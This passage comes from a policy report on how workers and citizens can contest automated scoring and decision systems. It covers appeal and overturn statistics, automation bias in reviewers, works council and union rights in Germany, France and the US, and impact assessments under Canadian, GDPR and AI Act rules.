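Her letter should therefore ask the warehouse to correct the two absences, restore what she lost in March, and find out whether the same rule has added absences to other records. The warehouse can ignore the last request more easily than the others. If it does, her dated letter still proves that it knew about the fault from that date.

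All of this assumes the swap rule is a mistake. Suppose the warehouse says it deliberately counts swaps as absences because they make planning harder. The label "absence" might still be misleading, but if the warehouse renames it "missed scheduled shift", the data are accurate and a reviewer has nothing to correct. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can satisfy data protection law while imposing unfair schedules or unreasonable targets. A right to contest decisions is therefore a poor way to challenge a rule, though it works well for finding decisions that depart from one.

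### How many people appeal, and how many win

Some of the best appeal figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover about half of the Americans in the public Medicare program. These plans often require approval before they pay for treatment. KFF, a US health research organization, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those at least in part. That is roughly 380,000 successful appeals and 3.6 million unchallenged denials.

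The figures don't show how many of these denials involved AI, because insurers don't have to report it. Some insurers do use software to assess requests. A 2024 report by the staff of a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating its process. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed to the rise, but the company could also have tightened its criteria in those years.

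An appeal can succeed even if the first decision was correct given the information available. An insurer may deny a scan because the request lacks a test result, then approve it when the doctor sends the result. This counts as an overturned denial, although the insurer denied the scan because the request was incomplete. The denial may still point to a problem with the system if the request form never asked for the test result.

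A second set of figures, much more clearly linked to automation, comes from social media. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge decisions to remove their posts or suspend their accounts. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and platforms cannot leave it to software alone. By the European Commission's count in early 2026, users had contested about 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Users can also take disputes to certified bodies outside the company. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

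Platforms must tell each user whether they used automation to make the decision, which they usually do for large volumes of content. The Commission's totals don't give separate reversal rates for automated and human decisions. The higher reversal rate at outside bodies may mean that independent reviewers are stricter, that the users who get that far have better cases, or both. At least one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, also decides for the user by default when a platform doesn't send it the disputed content. Platforms don't have to follow the outside bodies' rulings.

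### What an overturn rate measures

These percentages are not error rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 applications, and 2,000 of the refusals are wrong. Of the applicants wrongly refused, 5% appeal. Only 1% of those rightly refused appeal, because most of them can see that they don't qualify. Reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see and 5% of the right ones.

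| | Refusals | Appeals | Reversed on appeal | Reversed if reviewers check all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Right | 8,000 | 80 | 4 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 180 | 84 | 2,000 |

The overturn rate is 84 out of 180, or 47%, while the true error rate is 20%. A critic who said that the system gets nearly half its cases wrong would more than double the true rate. Appeals corrected only 80 of the 2,000 errors, and the other four overturned decisions had been correct. The operator could still make the system look excellent by saying that it corrected 84 mistakes out of 10,000 decisions.

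The overturn rate depends heavily on who appeals. If people who were rightly refused and people who were wrongly refused appealed equally often, an overturn rate of 47% would imply an error rate of 56%. Nobody can tell from the appeal figures alone whether they did.

Medicare Advantage shows a similar gap between the share of denials that are wrong and the share of appealed denials that are overturned. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department had experts examine 250 denials of prior approval, drawn at random from one week in June 2019 at 15 large insurers. About 13% of such denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved, while insurers overturn about 80% of the denials that are appealed. The two figures come from different years, and new paperwork explains some of the reversals, but doctors presumably also choose to appeal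 the denials they expect to win.

Plaintiffs suing the insurer UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital, has an error rate above 90%, because patients win more than 90% of their appeals. But the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and the results of those appeals don't establish the error rate for the other 99.8%. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

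An overturn rate is more useful as a trigger for review. Suppose a rule required the operator to re-examine all 10,000 refusals once the rate passed 40%. The same reviewers would then correct 1,600 errors instead of 80, but they would also wrongly reverse 5% of the 8,000 correct refusals, or 400 cases. Wrong outcomes would fall from 2,000 to 800.

Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm each kind of error does. There are four corrections for every new mistake, so a wrong approval would have to do four times as much harm as a wrong refusal before the gain was cancelled. That is unlikely for a parking permit but quite possible for a gun license. Reviewing 10,000 cases at half an hour each would also take one person about three years.

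A random sample of refusals is usually a better first step. Reviewers could check 400, whether or not anyone had appealed them, in about 200 hours. If the operator also tested its reviewers on cases with known answers, it could estimate the true error rate to within about five percentage points. The sample might also reveal the cause. If most errors came from one rule, as they may in Marta's warehouse, an engineer could find every absence that coincides with an approved swap and correct it, with little risk of introducing errors into correct records. Even when appeals are a poor measure of how common errors are, they can give the operator a reason to investigate and suggest where to start. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed, so that outsiders could see whether anyone had acted on what the appeals showed.

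### Reviewers who trust the machine

These calculations assume that reviewers catch 80% of the wrong refusals. One objection to this route is that they will catch fewer, because people tend to go along with a computer's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly, and the most experienced about 45%.

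If reviewers deferred this much, an overturn trigger would fail too. If they reversed only 30% of the wrong refusals in the example, appeals would produce 34 reversals out of 180, an overturn rate of 19%. The 40% trigger would never fire, and the operator could cite the low rate as evidence that its system worked well. Even if someone ordered a full review, it would correct 600 errors and add 400.

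*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports more encouraging results from three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Some deference to algorithms may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice, which also affects a manager who reviews a colleague's decision.

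An appeal also differs from the mammography task because the reviewer has a complainant telling them what went wrong, while the radiologists had no reason to suspect any particular suggestion. Medicare insurers overturn four-fifths of appealed denials, so their reviewers evidently don't always defer to the first answer. But those reviewers often receive new evidence from a doctor, and an applicant who doesn't know why a tool rejected them has nothing comparable to send.

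Operators can reduce deference by having reviewers reach their own answer before they see the system's. This would only partly help Marta, because a reviewer who never sees her score of 71 would still see the two absences that the software wrongly put in the record. To catch that kind of error, the reviewer must be able to check where the data came from, which in her case means asking the supervisor about the swaps.

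### People who never appeal

Appeals take time, confidence and knowledge of the rules, so they may mainly help people who have these. Property tax provides unusually good evidence because researchers can compare official valuations with market prices. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor valued homes with statistical models much simpler than current AI. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that minority homeowners there appealed less often, won less often when they did, and received smaller reductions when they won. Many of their homes were already overvalued, so the right to appeal added to the unfairness.

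The unequal use of appeals is mostly a reason to review the system as well as individual decisions, not a reason to abolish appeals. If a wealthy homeowner's appeal exposes a fault in the model and the assessor corrects it, neighbors who never appealed benefit too. If the assessor only lowers that homeowner's bill, the neighbors may pay slightly more tax to make up for it.

Procedures can also require less effort from people. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial of care on appeal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so a sick patient doesn't have to file another appeal. A similar rule at the first stage could require a human to review every refusal above a certain value, whether or not anyone complained.

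An overturn rate can't reveal a fault that affects only people who don't appeal. Suppose the warehouse software also miscounts the hours of temporary workers, who don't appeal because they want their contracts renewed. The overturn rate would be the same whether the software made 6 errors about them or 600. The warehouse could find the fault by checking a random sample, if it chose to. Otherwise, someone with less to fear has to report the fault for them.

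## Using a works council or a union agreement

A works council can complain on behalf of temporary workers who are afraid to. German law protects council members from dismissal, and they may ask the employer for information about the whole workforce, beyond Marta's own record. But only the council can use these powers, so Marta first has to persuade it to act.

If her warehouse is in Germany, the country's law on works councils, the Works Constitution Act, gives her two ways to try. Under section 85, she can take her complaint to the council, which must press the employer for a remedy if it thinks she is right. Under section 86a, she can propose a topic, and if 5% of the workforce supports it, the council must put it on the agenda of a meeting within two months. In a warehouse of 400 people, that takes 20 supporters. Few other laws require action once a certain number of ordinary workers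 ask for it, though this one requires only a discussion.

### Germany: no monitoring without consent

A German works council has the most influence before the software is introduced. While still planning the system, the warehouse must tell the council about it, hand over the necessary documents and discuss how it will affect people's work (section 90). The section has explicitly mentioned AI since 2021. The discussion must happen early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan, but the employer may still reject them.

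The council can also call in an expert at the employer's expense (section 80(3)). It usually has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the law has presumed this need when the subject is AI. The two sides must still agree on the person, the fee and the task. An employer can therefore save money by arguing that a program isn't AI. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, found that 28% of the works council members they surveyed in 2025 reported disputes with management over what counts as AI, up from 22% a year earlier. They suggest that the cost of experts may be one reason. Marta's warehouse could argue, perhaps correctly, that the swap rule isn't AI because it is three lines of ordinary code.

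The council's real power comes from section 87(1) no. 6, which requires its consent before the employer introduces or uses technical systems "designed to" monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads this as covering any system capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, warns employers that the rule covers AI systems that produce scores or performance signals. A reliability score for every worker clearly falls under it. Section 87 also covers working hours and the principles of pay, so Marta's council would have a say over the rota and the bonus even if the supervisor worked them out by hand.

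Not every AI tool needs the works council's consent. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The company couldn't see what employees typed, so it couldn't use the tool to monitor them.

If the two sides can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral chair, often a labour judge, breaks ties. The board's decision binds both sides, and the courts review it only on narrow grounds. The council's veto therefore lasts only until the board decides. In Marta's case, the board might allow the score on condition that approved swaps no longer count as absences.

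An employer that goes ahead without the works council's consent risks an injunction. The council needs to show only that the employer skipped a required step, not that the software is inaccurate. It can ask for a temporary order if the matter is urgent, though courts differ in how readily they grant one. Individual workers can benefit too, because the Federal Labour Court generally treats a measure that disadvantages employees as ineffective if the employer didn't get the council's required consent. If the warehouse never asked its council about the score, Marta could argue that the employer had no right to use it against her.

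A council can also find faults that individuals can't. It could compare the software's absences with the list of approved swaps for all 400 employees and find the swap rule in an afternoon. It would struggle to detect the 4% gap between women's and men's hours, because one warehouse has too few workers. If the company runs several warehouses, the central works council, which represents staff across its sites, could examine their data together.

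### After the council has said yes

Suppose the council approved the scheduling software two years ago. Section 87 covers a system's use as well as its introduction, so the council's consent doesn't extend to the provider's later updates. A change is likely to need fresh consent if it affects what the system can monitor or what the employer does with the results. Adding a reliability score to a plain scheduling program needs consent, but moving the program to a faster server doesn't. A new way of counting swaps is harder to classify, because the council would say it changes what the score measures and the warehouse would say it fixes a bug.

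Retraining causes a similar problem. A provider that retrains a model on new data may change hundreds of scores without adding any functions, and the release note may list only "performance improvements". The warehouse's managers might not notice the change, let alone tell the council. Brenscheidt advises employers to distinguish in advance between material changes, which reopen negotiations, and minor updates, which need only notice and a fixed time for review. That would work well if the employer didn't decide alone which updates are minor.

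The council is in a weaker position if nothing has changed and it simply regrets its consent. It will usually have consented in a works agreement, a written contract with the employer that applies directly to everyone at the site. Either side can end the agreement with three months' notice, unless they agreed otherwise. But under section 77(6), rules on matters that a conciliation board could decide stay in force until new ones replace them. The warehouse could therefore keep running the software on the old terms during the negotiations, and the council would need a decision from the board to stop it.

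### France: consultation before use

In French companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult the works council (the *comité social et économique*) before introducing technology that affects working conditions. The employer must wait for the council's opinion but can then ignore it. Courts have ordered some employers that skipped the consultation, or started using AI tools before it ended, to stop using the tools until they complete it.

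On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council. According to The National Law Review's *Deployment of AI in the Workplace in France* (2025), the company had begun introducing the tools during the consultation and defended this as a pilot phase. The court found that giving the tools to employees already counted as deployment.

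On 15 July 2025, a court in Créteil suspended AI tools that a trade-press company had given staff to transcribe recordings, polish texts and draft articles. The company had repeatedly refused its works council's request to negotiate rules for AI. The court let the company's internal working groups on AI continue. *L'IA suspendue*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes this as the first ruling to expressly treat an AI tool as "new technology" under the French Labour Code. On 29 January 2026, the Nanterre court again ordered an employer to consult its works council.

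Twelve days later, a court in Paris annulled a works council's vote to appoint an expert to study Copilot 365, Microsoft's office assistant. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the court ruled this way partly because the company was offering the tool to volunteers in a four-month trial and hadn't yet decided to adopt it. The court also found no specific task or post that the tool would change, and held that higher productivity is not in itself a risk to health.

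The highest court to rule in these cases was the Paris Court of Appeal, which suspended AI tools at a specialist media company on 21 May 2026. This was probably an appeal in the Créteil dispute, because the facts are so similar. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. It made no difference that some employees had already been using AI on their own initiative.

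In Créteil and before the Court of Appeal, the councils could point to tools that did identifiable parts of people's jobs. The Paris council faced a short, voluntary trial and could only predict harm. It also argued that Copilot was a major change to health, safety or working conditions, and didn't rely on the separate rule about new technology. CMS thinks that rule wouldn't have helped, because it applies only if the technology has foreseeable effects on work or workers. The appeal ruling doesn't settle the point, since the court found that the editorial assistant was likely to change people's tasks significantly.

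A council should therefore say exactly which tasks, hours or pay a tool will affect. Marta's council could do this in one sentence. A council should also track how long a trial lasts, because CMS accepts that it can demand consultation if the trial goes on so long that the decision risks being final before the council is consulted.

These orders enforced consultation, regardless of whether the tools worked well or treated staff fairly. French law generally treats a council as consulted after one month, or two if it appoints an expert, even if it hasn't given an opinion. The employer can then switch the same tool back on. The council can use the interruption to bargain, but a faulty swap rule could still be in place when the procedure ends.

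### Agreements that allow a later review

A union contract can set standards for an AI tool itself. The US news organization Politico had agreed with its journalists' union to give 60 days' notice and to bargain before introducing AI that would materially affect their jobs. It had also promised that any AI it used to gather news would have human oversight and meet its usual ethical standards. Politico then published AI-generated summaries of live political events and launched a tool that wrote reports for subscribers.

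The union took the dispute to arbitration, the private procedure that most US union contracts use instead of a court, and won in late 2025. The arbitrator found that Politico had skipped the notice and bargaining and that the tools lacked the human oversight the contract required, whereas the French judges had no such requirement to enforce.

Deutsche Telekom's agreements with its works councils focus on the period before a purchase. Management has to consult the council before buying new technology and outline the digital projects it plans for the next two years. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), published by the German trade union federation DGB, lists Telekom among the employers with successful models for introducing AI, along with IBM, Bosch and the city of Stuttgart. It recommends sorting systems by risk with a traffic-light scheme, assessing their effects on the workplace and running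 pilots in which staff give feedback.

Early consultation wouldn't have protected Marta from an update that arrived two years later. To cover later updates, an agreement needs clauses that apply while the software is running. The AI Act permits such clauses, because it allows collective agreements that protect workers better than it does.

| Clause | Possible wording for Marta's warehouse | What can happen without it |
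|---|---|---|
| Changes that reopen the agreement | Any new input, new use of the score or new way of counting attendance, and any update that shifts a group's average hours by more than 3% | An update changes the swap rule and nobody has to ask the council |
| Access to logs | The council and its expert may see versions, settings and inputs for the past 12 months | The March logs are gone by October |
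| Complaint count | Six complaints in a month about attendance data start a system review within 14 days | The supervisor corrects each rota by hand and the fault remains |
| Right to pause | The council may pause the use of the score for up to four weeks while the rest of the software keeps running | Workers keep losing money during the review |
| End date | Permission to use the score ends after two years unless both sides renew it | The old terms continue indefinitely |

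The right number of complaints to trigger a review depends on how many the warehouse normally gets. If it averages two a month about attendance data, a trigger of six in a month would fire by chance about once in five years. If a fault adds five a month, that trigger has a 70% chance of firing in the first month and a 90% chance within two. A trigger of three would catch the fault sooner but would also fire by chance in about one month out of three.

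These figures apply only if people complain independently. A union in a pay dispute could easily find six volunteers to complain, so the first stage of the review should take little work. Someone could start by checking 50 recorded absences against the supervisor's list of swaps, and call in the engineers only if some don't match.

The right to pause is easier to negotiate if it is narrow. A warehouse operator that can't draw up next week's rota without the software will resist a clause that lets the council switch off the whole system, but it could manage for a month without the score. The agreement should specify how the operator will allocate shifts and bonuses during a pause, so that the pause doesn't start another dispute.

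In Germany, an end date alone does not end the employer's permission to use the score, because under section 77(6) the agreement's rules on monitoring continue to apply after it expires unless the agreement says otherwise. If the agreement excludes this effect, the employer needs new consent or a decision from the conciliation board to keep using the score.

Some of these clauses also suit employers. Brenscheidt's guide advises them to write down how they will test for bias, which results will trigger action and how they will fix any bias they find. It also recommends limiting who may see performance data and how long the company keeps it, because this is often the council's greatest concern.

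### How often councils get this far

The best evidence on what works councils do comes from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which surveyed 385 German companies by telephone in 2024 and 440 in 2025. Interviewers spoke to a manager at every company and to a works council member, usually the chair, at 224 companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025. All the companies had a works council and at least 50 employees, and they were in manufacturing, energy and service industries where AI is relatively useful. This route therefore has a better chance at these companies than at most workplaces.

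Even there, only about half the councils took part in decisions about technology. In 2025, 53% were involved in introducing it, 44% in monitoring its use and 35% in planning it. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack call the other half "conflict-ridden" because these councils repeatedly have to fight for legal rights they already have. The share of councils that said management had told them enough to understand the AI in use rose from 25% to 37%. Half had taken no steps to build expertise in AI, and only 17% had used their right to a paid expert.

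Agreements on AI are still rare but are spreading quickly. Four companies reported one in 2024. In 2025, 31 did, or about one in eight of the councils interviewed. Among companies surveyed in both years, the number rose from two to 12, so the increase isn't just a result of surveying different companies. The DGB reports a union survey of roughly 10,000 employees in chemicals, mining and energy, in which about a third said their company had a works agreement on AI. Some of them may have been thinking of a general agreement on computer systems.

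The Weizenbaum surveys don't show how often a council got a system changed or stopped. In the 2025 survey, 21 companies said they had dropped an AI application in human resources after a pilot, but Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute such decisions mainly to disappointed expectations. Asking councils what came of their last request for a system review would be more useful here than asking again about their involvement.

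A small laboratory experiment suggests that involving workers and their representatives can improve a system's design. In *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD working paper, Milanez (2025) had workers from three German manufacturing firms use a simulated algorithmic management system whose settings could favor productivity or job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version that they thought would keep the productivity gains while improving the jobs.

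This is modest evidence for consultation. The participants judged the design themselves, and firms that volunteer for such an experiment probably get on with their councils better than most. The paper calls for more participants, industries and countries. The discussions also concerned a new system, which no one yet had a reason to defend, whereas Marta's warehouse would have to admit that its software had been withholding bonuses since March.

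### Workplaces without a council

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but only 7% of eligible firms have one, according to a DGB figure from May 2026 reported by ad-hoc-news. Large firms are much more likely to have a council, so the share of employees covered is higher, probably more than a third. Still, most people in Germany who work under a scoring system can't use any of the rights described above. Contracts like Politico's are even rarer in the United States, where unions represent only a small minority of private-sector workers.

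Three regional labour courts held in 2024 and 2025 that workers in a delivery area run mainly through an app can't elect their own works council. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025) explains that a council needs human managers on site to deal with, and that instructions from an app don't count as management. The Federal Labour Court appears to have taken the same view on appeal in January 2026.

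These riders may still be able to vote for a council at a larger unit, such as the nearest city with a management office, but that council's members may never have worked in the riders' area. Perversely, a company that hands more of its local management to software makes it harder for workers to elect a council that could question it.

### The employers' case

Employers' main complaint is delay. Brenscheidt argues that AI changes faster than co-determination (the German system of shared decisions) can keep up with. A works agreement binds the company for a set term and takes months to end, while the tools it names may be gone within 18 months. If several departments negotiate separately, the council can ask all of them for the strictest terms that any one has accepted.

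As Brenscheidt also recommends, the agreement can regulate a use, such as deciding on pay, without naming a product, so it doesn't become obsolete when the product does. A clause on material changes also helps employers, because it lets them install minor updates without renegotiating.

The objection that works councils cause delay is harder to dismiss. In heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, Krzywdzinski concedes that consulting a council may occasionally slow a rollout but considers the time well spent. The DGB says that early involvement saves work later. Brenscheidt reports that negotiations are shorter when companies brief their council on AI before proposing a specific system. All three claims are plausible, but none is supported by measurements of how long councils delay AI systems or how many faults they catch in that time.

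Suppose the scheduling software saves the warehouse €8,000 a month and the council delays it by four months, at a cost of €32,000. If the swap fault would otherwise cost workers €208,000 over a year, the delay is worth it as long as the negotiations have at least a 15% chance of preventing the fault. The chance may well be lower, because people rarely ask about swapped shifts until the software has miscounted one. A right to reopen the agreement later would be more likely to catch this fault, and it wouldn't delay the software's introduction.

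The DGB also cites research on industrial robots by the ifo Institute, which it describes as close to business. Three years after automation, pay was 10% higher and productivity 30% higher in plants with works councils than in plants without. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of plant that has a council. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that councils generally prevent companies from automating profitably.

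German unions want works councils to have stronger rights over AI. The DGB's proposals would let councils start negotiations on AI themselves, force employers to agree on a procedure for introducing it, and require an assessment of its effects in every workplace. Employers haven't accepted these proposals. In December 2026, the two sides reached a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

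### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Union's planned Quality Jobs Act could give all employees some of these protections. The European Commission had not proposed it by the end of November 2026, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission hadn't said whether the act would be one directive or several laws.

The clearest guide to the content of the Quality Jobs Act is a consultation of unions and employers that ran until 28 September. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five priorities. The aims are to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. That wording could support measures ranging from a posted notice to a right to suspend a system.

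*Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) sets out what the main parties want. The European Parliament asked in December 2025 for a directive that would guarantee human oversight of AI at work and require employers to inform and consult workers. BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness and weaken negotiations between employers and unions. The European Trade Union Confederation wants binding rules that keep humans in control. It complained in a statement published by industriAll Europe that the Commission's options often stop short of legislation.

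Aloisi and De Stefano want unions to bargain over how employers design and introduce these systems, because workers have little influence if they first hear about a system shortly before it is installed. They would also apply the rules to all algorithmic management, whether or not the software counts as AI. Marta's council would then no longer have to argue about whether three lines of code entitle it to an expert.

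Any such right is probably years away. The Platform Work Directive took five years to get from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, a directive proposed now would take effect in Marta's warehouse at the end of 2031.

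## Reopening an impact assessment

Marta's warehouse has probably already done an impact assessment, a documented examination of a system's likely effects on people, usually made before the system is used. If Marta could make the warehouse redo it, she would get a system review, because the assessment covers everyone the software scores. Canada and the European Union both require such assessments, but neither gives her standing to have one reopened.

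### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's procedure is unusually open. Since April 2020, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to assess any new system that makes or supports an administrative decision about someone, such as granting a visa or a benefit. The directive is government policy, not a statute, and it doesn't bind companies.

A department fills in a questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again before the system goes live, then publishes the second version. The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything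 higher. Earning at least 80% of the points for precautions reduces the risk score by 15%. With that reduction, a system with 90 risk points would drop from 53% to 45%, and so from Level III to Level II.

The level matters because it decides how much scrutiny the system gets. These are the main requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025:

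| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | By a human | By a human |
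| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Two scoring rules disadvantage affected people. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so an unknown risk scores no higher than no risk. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 75 points for precautions, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 65 points, or 87%, and qualify for the discount.

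### Scoring one assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada runs the country's unemployment benefits. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer has to recalculate the benefit, which happens about 300,000 times a year. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the claims where the model predicted no change and give officers the rest.

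Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the points for every answer, so anyone can check the total. The maximums come from an older version of the tool's page, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat apparently used at the time.

| Risk area | Points | Maximum | Where the points came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 | Service would be slow without the system |
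| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | Neither secret nor hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 7 | It concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | 42 | Two for partial automation, and the lowest score on seven questions about harm |
| Data | 18 | 44 | Personal information, several sources, links to other systems |
| Total | 30 | 126 | |

The total of 30 is 24% of the maximum, which makes the system Level I. With 33 points it would have been Level II, and the department would have needed a peer review, a public notice and an explanation for each person refused. The system's precautions earned 29 of 46 points, or 63%, too few to lower its score.

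Most of the risk points come from the data the model uses, and few come from its possible effects on claimants. The department answered that claimants were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high. Those answers are debatable for people who have lost their jobs, though the model handles only claims that have ended or gone dormant.

The department explained little in its written answers. It pasted the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, into its answers to six questions, including one on why the effect on people's rights would be small. In two other answers, it reported both that the system connects to other IT systems and that it uses information in a closed system with no such connections. Correcting either answer would leave the system at Level I, but the contradiction suggests that nobody checked the form carefully.

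A claimant would find the answer on economic harm the most useful. The department reported that the model correctly identifies unchanged claims 90% of the time. If that means 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged are marked correctly, then 10,000 of every 100,000 claims closed this way should have led to a different benefit. The department recognized that some of these people would be owed money, but still rated the economic impact as little or none. It planned to catch errors through random checks and by recalculating a claim whenever the claimant inquired. But because Level I requires no notice, claimants may not know they have a reason to inquire.

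Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to review and update their impact assessments "on a scheduled basis", including when a system's functions or scope change, but each department chooses its own schedule. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that a significant modification calls for a new assessment. A claimant who wants an assessment redone can challenge the decision about their benefit, but the directive gives them no way to challenge the assessment itself. If the department ignores its duty to update, the Treasury Board decides on any penalty.

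When the government revised the directive, it considered a rule closer to a trigger for reassessment. Its November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024), would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. A department would then find it hard to ignore a hundred complaints about closed claims. But it would still decide whether to respond with a new assessment or a reminder to staff.

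### The two European assessments

Marta's warehouse almost certainly had to carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. The duty applies to processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, including systematic scoring that leads to decisions with significant effects. The controller must describe the processing, show why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and explain how it will reduce them.

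Article 35 requires the controller to seek the views of the people affected, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a controller that decides not to ask should record why. But the controller doesn't have to publish the assessment, so Marta may not see the risks it lists or the reason nobody asked her about them.

The controller must review the processing against its assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. The warehouse could argue that the risk hasn't changed, since the swap rule has been there from the start and Marta has only now learned of it. The words "where necessary" give her a good answer, because an assessment that missed a fault needs correcting whenever someone finds the fault. But Article 35 doesn't oblige the warehouse to reply to her.

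Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk systems, mandatory from December 2027. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't apply to ordinary private employers, so Marta's warehouse won't have to do an assessment.

A covered deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority. The article doesn't require the deployer to consult anyone, although a recital encourages it. The deployer must update the assessment if it "considers" that any of this information is out of date.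 A welfare claimant can send the welfare office proof that its assessment is wrong, but the office doesn't have to update the assessment unless it agrees.

Article 27 also lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, which saves work. After piloting its own fundamental rights assessment, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) similarly recommended more coordination when municipalities use the same algorithm. But if 30 towns rely on one assessment, they all repeat its mistakes, and a resident who gets one town to correct a mistake won't have changed anything in the other 29.

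### Four occasions for a new assessment

A deployer might reassess a system on a fixed date, after a change, after an incident, or because someone asked.

| Occasion | Canada's directive | GDPR Article 35 | AI Act Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a date | Yes, on the department's own schedule | No fixed date | No |
| After a change to the system | Yes, if functions or scope change | Yes, if the risk changes | If the deployer considers the assessment out of date |
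| After an incident | No separate duty in the 2023 text | If it shows that a review is necessary | If the deployer considers the assessment out of date |
| On request | No | No | No |

A scheduled reassessment can find faults that nobody has complained about. But if the warehouse reassessed its software every two years, and faults began at random times, the next reassessment would come a year after a fault began, on average.

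Reassessing after a change is faster, but someone has to recognize that the change matters. It also misses changes outside the software. Marta's software may have counted absences correctly until the warehouse started letting people swap shifts, and no update log would show the new policy.

Dramatic incidents usually get attention. A leak of everyone's attendance records would probably lead to a new assessment, while a missing €10 bonus probably wouldn't, even if it happened to 400 people every week.

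Marta can start a reassessment herself only if she has a right to request one. With that right, she could contribute what she knows about the swaps, and the warehouse wouldn't have to notice the problem first. The right wouldn't help a rejected job applicant who doesn't know that a tool was involved, so it can't replace scheduled reviews.

### How often departments publish and update

Canadian departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The federal register released in November 2025 lists 409 AI systems, but many of them don't need an assessment. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use. Some of these may still support decisions about the public, so readers can't tell from the register how many assessments are missing. The law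 scholar Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "and some are". Scassa suggests linking each register entry to its assessment and showing when the department last updated it.

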